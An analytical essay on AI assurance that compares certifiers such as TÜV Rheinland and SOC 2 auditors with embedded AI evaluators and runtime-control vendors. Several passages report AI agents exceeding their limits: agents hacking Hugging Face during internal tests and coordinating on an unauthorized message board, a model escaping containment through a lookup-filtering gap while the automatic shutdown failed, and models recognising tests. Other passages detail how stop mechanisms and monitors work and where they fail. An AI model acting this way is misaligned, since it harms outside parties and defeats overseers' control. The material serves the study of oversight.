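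Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, told the German certifier TÜV Rheinland that it filled its implants with an approved silicone gel called Nusil, but from October 2002 it used an unapproved gel. TÜV Rheinland renewed PIP's certificates several times and audited the company repeatedly between 2004 and 2009 without detecting the unapproved gel. The French health products agency discovered the fraud in an inspection in March 2010. TÜV Rheinland then suspended the certificates, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month.

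PIP's own records showed that it bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. PIP had deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but had not invented Nusil purchases to replace them. TÜV's auditors said they had checked the purchasing department. They could have compared Nusil purchases with implant production, or asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

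The French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV Rheinland had the right to make unannounced visits but did not use it. Access is similarly worth little to AI evaluators if they look only at what the developer has prepared. A developer that knew the date of an audit could tidy its logs or brief its staff beforehand, though an embedded evaluator with permanent access would be harder to prepare for.

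TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the certifier's defense. It says PIP systematically concealed the fraud, and that a notified body's job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. Criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was one of PIP's victims. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they must take all necessary steps once they have evidence that a device may not comply.

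The civil cases in France turned on whether TÜV had such evidence:

1. In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV Rheinland responsible. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) says that it accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 for lack of proof that they had the certified implant.
2. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation agreed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance, because the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly. But it quashed the damages. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted it in November 2004.
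3. The court sent the question of damages to Lyon. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, it also quashed a Paris ruling that had limited TÜV's liability to the period after September 2006, and a Versailles ruling that had rejected more than 200 women in Sweden.
4. Two rulings in 2024, which Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarize, confirmed that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect.

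TÜV Rheinland's final bill is uncertain. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards to 13 women that averaged 16,555 euros. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received that much, the total would be about 223 million euros. TÜV Rheinland, with annual revenue of more than 2 billion euros, could survive that, but a small AI evaluator could not. The women's lawyers have also been pursuing TÜV for well over a decade. Liability this slow and uncertain probably does less to keep auditors alert than a good chance of being caught within a year or two.

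The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and governments vet the bodies more strictly before designating them. Fewer bodies qualified, queues for certificates grew, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028 because it feared shortages in hospitals. A certificate requirement holds only if the legislature is willing to let uncertified products leave the market. If a law required certificates for frontier models and only two or three evaluators could issue them, developers would have a strong case for a similar delay.

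### SOC 2 reports and buyers who want the paperwork

Before buying cloud software, companies often ask the provider for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well the provider protects customers' data. The provider chooses and pays the accounting firm. No law requires the report, but a start-up without one can lose a large contract. SOC 2 is the case most like the present market for AI assurance, and AI companies already commission these reports for their own products.

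Many buyers want a SOC report mainly to complete a file, though they could use it to learn about a supplier's weaknesses. An industry has grown up to supply these reports quickly. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and refer clients to networks of accounting firms, some of which sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from such a firm can be identical apart from the client's logo.

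In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver made much more serious accusations against one vendor, Delve, which had raised $32 million from investors the year before. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company gave clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. DeepDelver, who worked for one of Delve's clients, also said that the price of a SOC 2 report fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification included, once the client mentioned a competitor.

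Delve has denied the allegations, which remain unproven. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had quietly removed Delve from its directory. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if certifications like these prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal risk.

Whatever the truth about Delve, sham SOC 2 reports would be hard for buyers to detect because the reports are confidential. Each buyer sees only the one it asked for, so nobody notices if a hundred companies have received the same text. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, has tried to fix this through peer review, in which accounting firms check each other's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that reviewers who see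 warning signs should now compare several of a firm's reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments and tests. That should catch crude copying, but it does not give buyers a reason to care whether the report is good.

SOC 2 also shows that customer demand, which Brundage and colleagues hope will support AI auditing, is not enough on its own. Demand created a large market for reports, but then cheaper ways to satisfy it emerged. Much like a regulatory license, a SOC 2 report can be valuable to its owner because a contract requires it, even if nobody learns anything from it. Buyers would probably read the reports more carefully if they had to bear the losses from a supplier's failure themselves.

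### How the certifiers compare

| | Ship classification society | UL | Boeing's certification unit | Notified body | SOC 2 auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Surveys of the ship and its records | Product samples and surprise factory visits | Very good, as Boeing employees | Good on paper, but PIP knew when auditors were coming | Often whatever the client supplies |
| Publication without consent | Class status, but not full survey reports | Names of certified products, but not failed tests | No, but it can report to the FAA | Mainly to authorities | No |
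| Setting the test | Yes, within international rules | Yes, even for rival laboratories | No, the FAA does | No, the law does | Partly, within AICPA criteria |
| Stopping deployment | Yes, unless another society accepts the ship | Yes, where codes or shops insist on a mark | Yes, on the FAA's behalf | Yes, unless another body approves | Only by costing the client a sale |
| Tenure | No | No | No, although the law forbids interference | No | No |
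| Who enforces the certificate | Insurers, flag states and ports | Building inspectors, retailers and insurers | The FAA | National authorities | Corporate buyers |

None of these certifiers has secure tenure, yet ship classification societies and UL still change what their clients do, because enforcers care about the result and a client that leaves would struggle to find an easier test elsewhere. Notified bodies have a stronger legal position, but manufacturers could shop among them, and the authorities did not check their work closely enough. An AI certifier without tenure would need both an enforcer with its own money or reputation at stake and a pass mark that rival certifiers could not lower.

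These cases are famous, so they are a biased sample. People study the *Erika*, PIP and the 737 MAX because they were disasters, but few people write about a tanker that stayed afloat because a surveyor ordered new steel. UL is famous because it succeeded, while voluntary marks that shops and insurers ignored have mostly been forgotten. The cases can show how a certifier gains or loses leverage, but not how often each happens.

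Shipping has better data than most industries on the second question. European and Canadian port authorities publish the share of each classification society's ships that they detain for faults the society should have caught. These figures include ships that never come close to sinking. Nobody publishes an equivalent record for AI evaluators.

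## What evaluators inside frontier AI companies can see, publish and change

Nobody scores AI evaluators the way port authorities score classification societies, but the evaluators have published a good deal about what the companies showed them, what they had to leave out of their reports, and sometimes what the companies did about their findings.

### From testing finished models to working on site

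METR, then called ARC Evals, published its first results, on GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between then and September 2026. Developers took part in 12. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR did not need the developers' help. It does need their help to test a model before release.

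Testing just before a launch can be rushed. In April 2025, METR complained about how little time OpenAI had given it to test o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have elicited better performance, so its results may have understated the models' capabilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

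Evaluators also had little control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers, which required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Anything they learned from using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, even if they had designed the test themselves. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but a tester who found something alarming before a launch could not warn anyone outside OpenAI without the company's permission.

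Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

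This argument grew stronger in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Apollo Research argues that testing the final model could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigate on its premises. They spent a total of six days there and focused mostly on the events of July 7 to 13, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that they produced 91 pages and that OpenAI had granted the access voluntarily. The investigation shows that outsiders with inside access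 can learn a lot quickly, but that they depend on the company to invite them. A company with a more embarrassing incident could have kept them out.

METR had been getting deeper access at Anthropic for some time. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For another review in March 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

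### One exercise at four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The exercise assessed each company's own use of AI, whether or not it was about to release a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains how it worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.
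2. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose.
4. METR then wrote a public report covering all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

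METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. METR expected the risk to get substantially worse within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

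The four companies had no right to block this conclusion, an improvement on OpenAI's earlier contracts. But any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR had agreed not to disclose a withdrawal. Although all four stayed, readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole. Ratings shopping similarly raises the average published rating, even when every rater is honest.

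METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons probably reduced its influence the most. A finding that all four companies have a problem gives customers no reason to switch from one to another, so no company loses business by ignoring it.

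### How much confidence a check can give

A reader who sees that an outside organization has "assessed" a company cannot tell whether it spent a week reading documents or a year inside. Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for a particular system. They recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
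- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust and covers the company's systems and processes more fully. It was not feasible in January 2026.
- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to matter. It was not feasible either.

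Suppose a company says it monitors every internal use of its best model. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of its monitoring and ask questions about it. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the description with internal records and interview the engineers who run the system. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had falsified the records or was running a copy of the model on computers the auditor did not know about.

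METR's exercise at the four companies probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered whole companies and used a lot of non-public information, but METR had to work largely with what the companies chose to provide.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire when they stop being true. A frontier developer may have a much more capable model within months, whereas an airliner's design changes little after certification. An annual audit of a developer could be accurate when published and badly out of date by the time of the next one.

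### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It also works with Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

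OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four organizations with narrower tasks. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

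| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR assesses risks across the company; Accenture tests models and safeguards | Each assessor has an agreed topic |
| Length | METR's access is ongoing; the Accenture plan covers five years | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Pay | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no pay | METR and Transluce take no pay, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
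| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's reports but cannot veto them | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Staff interviews | Embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
| Right to halt training or release | None announced | None announced |

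OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's embedded assessment pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, also states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

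Some caution by developers is reasonable, because evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach anything sensitive.

A more serious limit is that Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the main argument for embedding evaluators was that a model may be dangerous before its release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive its complete findings. It could not tell the public while OpenAI kept the model in-house. The committee would have good reason to act on such findings, but only it and the executives could do so.

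The rule on interviews also gives OpenAI a lot of control. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a team ignored a warning during training. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, for example from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule stops evaluators from publishing rumors as fact, but if auditors mainly need people to talk to, as Chiodo argued, it also weakens one of their best sources.

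Apollo Research's other terms are quite good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain publicly how its work was limited. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the pilot.

METR has more freedom than the assessors at OpenAI, but Anthropic has heavily redacted METR's work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, and so far that has proved accurate. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the company had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted so much of the evidence to withhold information that could speed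 up other AI developers.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, because it was too commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee, which has some political authority, therefore has to rely on a summary from METR, whose six people can see the evidence but have no authority over Anthropic.

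### What findings have changed

The clearest example of an outside finding changing a developer's work comes from OpenAI's 2025 safety testing of gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm. Outside reviewers studied OpenAI's method for several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which changes it adopted and why it rejected the others. METR also published an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response, so the evidence does not come only from the developer.

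In March 2026, a METR researcher working with Anthropic found several flaws in the company's internal monitoring, and METR (2026) reported that some had since been patched.

The changes to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report are slightly less certain. METR had judged the report's argument about automated research inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found that the survey was too small, asked imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

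METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The second review is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to revise its argument. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the model's risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. Anthropic had already released the model, so it could improve the report's argument without changing its decision to release.

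Evaluators can also use publication to correct the impression a company gives. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a criticism that someone with only the public report could not have made.

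Other claims of influence are weaker. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments had shaped its deployment decisions, but the only specific change it described was to its gpt-oss tests. White's letter follows METR's "serious" findings with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but Amodei made that call in September, two months before METR published its assessment, so the assessment cannot have prompted it. METR's president testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack after METR's investigation, but that does not show that any developer changed its plans as a result.

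No evaluator in these cases delayed or stopped a release that the developer wanted. The developers accepted criticism that was easy to accept, so it is hard to say what they would have done if METR had asked for a six-month delay. Evaluators may also have influence that outsiders can't see, since a company that expects a harsh review might fix a problem beforehand and never mention it. But a company with good internal reviewers might do the same, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reviewers had prompted the fix.

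### Money and personal ties

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

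Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic's fees would not ruin it. By the honesty condition described earlier, that makes it a safer evaluator than a small firm with only a few AI developers as clients. But Accenture also sells businesses help with using AI, and a damning report on Claude would be awkward for it because it recommends and relies on the model. Anthropic wrote a month later that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

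METR relies on donations instead of fees, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. However, developers give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would raise METR's costs.

Critics have focused on METR's personal connections. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and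 safety officials added that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well qualified to judge models.

Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candor but thinks METR understated the problem. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust METR, but it does not make it easier for an evaluator to write a damaging report about a friend's work.

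Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was in unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce bars staff from evaluating a developer if they or their spouses have a significant financial interest in it. Because its current work is at OpenAI and its biggest group of donors works at Anthropic, a suspicious reader could ask whether it might be too hard on OpenAI, but there is no evidence that it has been.

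Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might try again, so Goodfire's owners would have reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much assurance.

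### What evaluators asked for and what they got

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter set out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Neither developer meets all of them. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found OpenAI's terms unacceptable.

To keep evaluators independent, AI Evaluator Forum signatories wanted them to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. METR appears to meet this condition at both developers, but Accenture clearly does not. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, 2026, the day the signatories' letter appeared.

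The letter also called for several evaluators with different expertise, who could disagree publicly with each other and with the company. Both developers have appointed several, but OpenAI gave each of its assessors a different topic. If Apollo Research and Transluce examine different questions, they are unlikely to reach conflicting answers, and nobody will learn how much the result depended on the choice of evaluator.

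The third condition was openness. Transluce's direct route to a board committee comes close to meeting it, but the ban on publishing results about internal models does not. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge, because the letter lets companies protect critical interests in intellectual property, and Anthropic could argue that information useful to its competitors qualifies. The letter may therefore permit the kind of redaction that makes METR's work so hard to check.

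They also asked for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Donations give METR and Transluce some of this protection, but neither has announced a guarantee that it could stay on site after such a report. The OpenAI pilots are so short that the company could retaliate without dismissing anyone, by declining to arrange another assessment.

Finally, the letter asked for the same access that a company's highly privileged employees have. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to this. Apollo Research made a similar request on September 29, 2026, and seven weeks later accepted "scoped rules of access" at OpenAI. Apollo called the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

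The evaluators may have been sensible to accept less than they asked for, because a first assessment could build the trust needed for a better one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalized the details.

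## Companies that monitor and block AI systems in use

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can study a model closely, but neither company has announced giving them any way to stop it. Runtime control software can block an AI agent's action before it takes effect, and buyers pay high prices for the companies that sell it. In the latest large deal, F5, which already sells software for managing network traffic, plans to buy the AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million (Otto, 2026).

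### Following one payment

Suppose a bank's AI agent receives an invoice for $48,000 and wants to pay it. The bank has routed the agent's traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between the agent, the model it relies on and the bank's other systems. The request then goes through six steps:

1. The gateway confirms which agent is making the request and what it has permission to use.
2. It applies the bank's rules. The agent may pay only approved suppliers, and a person must approve anything over $10,000.
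3. It forwards the request to the model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The model reads the invoice and proposes a payment.
4. A filter checks the model's answer for leaked data or signs of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads.
5. Because the amount is over $10,000, an employee in the payments team must approve it.
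6. The gateway records the request, the decision and the name of the person who approved it.

Real products combine or reorder these steps. Panicly, a very small supplier, checks the customer's key, loads the rules, estimates the request's size, applies the rules, forwards or blocks the request, and writes a record. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a security company with more than 70,000 customers, completed its purchase of the gateway maker Portkey in May. It says its gateway will inspect all of a customer's AI traffic and authenticate every agent interaction.

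In a typical arrangement, the bank controls most of the steps:

| Step | Who writes the rule | Who can override it | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The bank | The bank's administrators | Agents stop working, or an impostor gets in |
| Policy rule | The bank, perhaps from the supplier's template | A manager with permission | Payments stop, or go ahead unchecked |
| Model call | The developer, for the model's own safeguards | The developer | The agent gets no answer unless the gateway tries another model |
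| Output filter | The supplier builds it, and the bank sets how strict it is | The bank | The filter misses an attack or blocks a genuine payment |
| Approval | The bank | A more senior employee | The payment waits, or goes ahead without approval |
| Log | The supplier sets the format, and the bank decides how long to keep it | The bank's administrators | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |

When a control breaks down, it can "fail closed", which blocks everything, or "fail open", which lets everything through. If the bank makes 1,000 payments an hour and the gateway is down for 15 minutes, failing closed delays 250 payments and failing open sends 250 without a check. A bank that fears fraud might accept the delays, while a hospital using an agent to order urgent supplies might not. The customer usually makes this choice, since it suffers most of the harm either way.

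Customers also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily payments are fraudulent, and the filter catches 90% of those but stops 1% of the good ones. Each day it stops nine bad payments and about 100 good ones. Staff who keep having to release good payments will want the filter loosened, and the supplier has little choice but to agree.

Checking one action at a time can also miss an attack spread over several. An agent might change a supplier's bank details in the morning and pay that supplier in the afternoon, and neither action would look suspicious alone. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes a rule language from the network company Cisco for detecting such attacks.

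### Why this is different from an audit

Runtime control can detect a harmful action and block it, whereas an audit only checks the system, and any response is a separate step. The customer also has more reason to want an honest check than a company paying its own auditor does. A bank loses money if its filter lets a fraudulent payment through, so a supplier can't win the bank's business simply by being lenient. But this holds only when the customer bears the loss. A marketing firm whose AI agent sends misleading messages to strangers might be happy with a weak filter.

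The bigger limitation is that the customer's gateway covers only the customer's use of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse and misbehavior after release. A bank's gateway operates only in the last stage.

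Some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened before deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, where no customer's software could have intercepted them. Companies that monitor AI systems in use also don't decide whether a model is released. In September 2026, OpenAI itself chose to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

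A runtime-control supplier therefore has an uneven mix of the five powers. It has excellent access to its own customers' traffic but no access to a model's training. It probably can't publish much of what it sees, because the logs contain customers' business secrets. It designs the filters, while customers decide how strict to make them. It can stop individual actions but not a release. Its tenure is more secure than METR's in one respect, because the developer did not hire it and cannot dismiss it, but the customers whose agents it blocks can.

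### Who holds the stop button

Developers have their own runtime controls, and OpenAI's partly failed in September 2026. An internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

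OpenAI had said in August that it would halt a flagged process unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If that rule was in force by September, the run went on about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it connects every research workload that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a stop works:

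1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

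The process takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests until Control Room is working again, which should prevent some failures like the one in September. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders a stop, so the system doesn't help if the monitors miss the problem. Monitoring also becomes less reliable as models show less of their reasoning.

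OpenAI operates both the monitors and the mechanism for stopping jobs. Outside evaluators have found flaws in developers' monitoring, and letting them order a stop as well would not be technically hard. Since jobs need permission to keep running, OpenAI could require a second permission that an outside evaluator renews each day. The evaluator could then veto training and internal use by withholding that permission, which would stop the job. But OpenAI would have to agree to this, or a government would have to insist on it.

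Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies that use AI to control the off switch for their own systems. In an October 2026 article on X, he wrote, "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it," and argued that these companies should treat every frontier model as an insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) explains his reasoning. Nobody can trace a model's behavior to particular training data as engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, so he thinks the controls should sit outside the model and the company using it should decide what it can reach.

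Several of Nadella's seven principles would create work for outside suppliers. Under these principles, audits should not depend on the model under review, no model should check its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can secretly alter. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), Nadella also said that companies should not simply rely on model makers' assurances. But someone the company has authorized, presumably an employee in most cases, would have the power to pause a model mid-task. Assurance providers would supply tools and evidence, and the company would decide when to pause the model.

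Nadella's advice also suits Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and security software to the companies he is advising. Three months earlier, after Nadella warned businesses that they were paying for AI twice, Nolan (2026) asked in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* whether large technology companies were turning against the frontier developers. The argument for outside controls may still be right, but Microsoft's interest in it means that the developers' strongest rivals for control of deployment may be other large technology companies.

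### Who sells runtime control

The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools for securing AI agents on November 20, 2026. They included 23 platforms for watching agents and enforcing policy, 17 filters, and 17 gateways or scanners for the connections between agents and other software. Most of the rest test agents, manage their identities or record what they do. Of the 102 tools, 42 were open source and 28 belonged to a parent company or had changed owners. The directory doesn't count customers, so it can't show who dominates the market.

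New independent firms keep appearing. In September 2026, Riley (2026), in *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*, covered one entrant, and Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, covered another. Many of the better-known ones have sold themselves to larger security companies:

- Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which scans models and protects them in use. SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* gave an earlier estimate of $650–700 million for the price.
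- Check Point bought Lakera, a Swiss firm that protects AI agents. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* presents the $300 million as an estimate, because the companies did not disclose the price.
- F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million, the firmest of these figures, since it comes from F5 itself.

The buying continued in August 2026, when Fortinet, another security company, bought Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026). In November, Deutscher wrote that CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, would buy two startups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, for a reported $495 million (*CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026).

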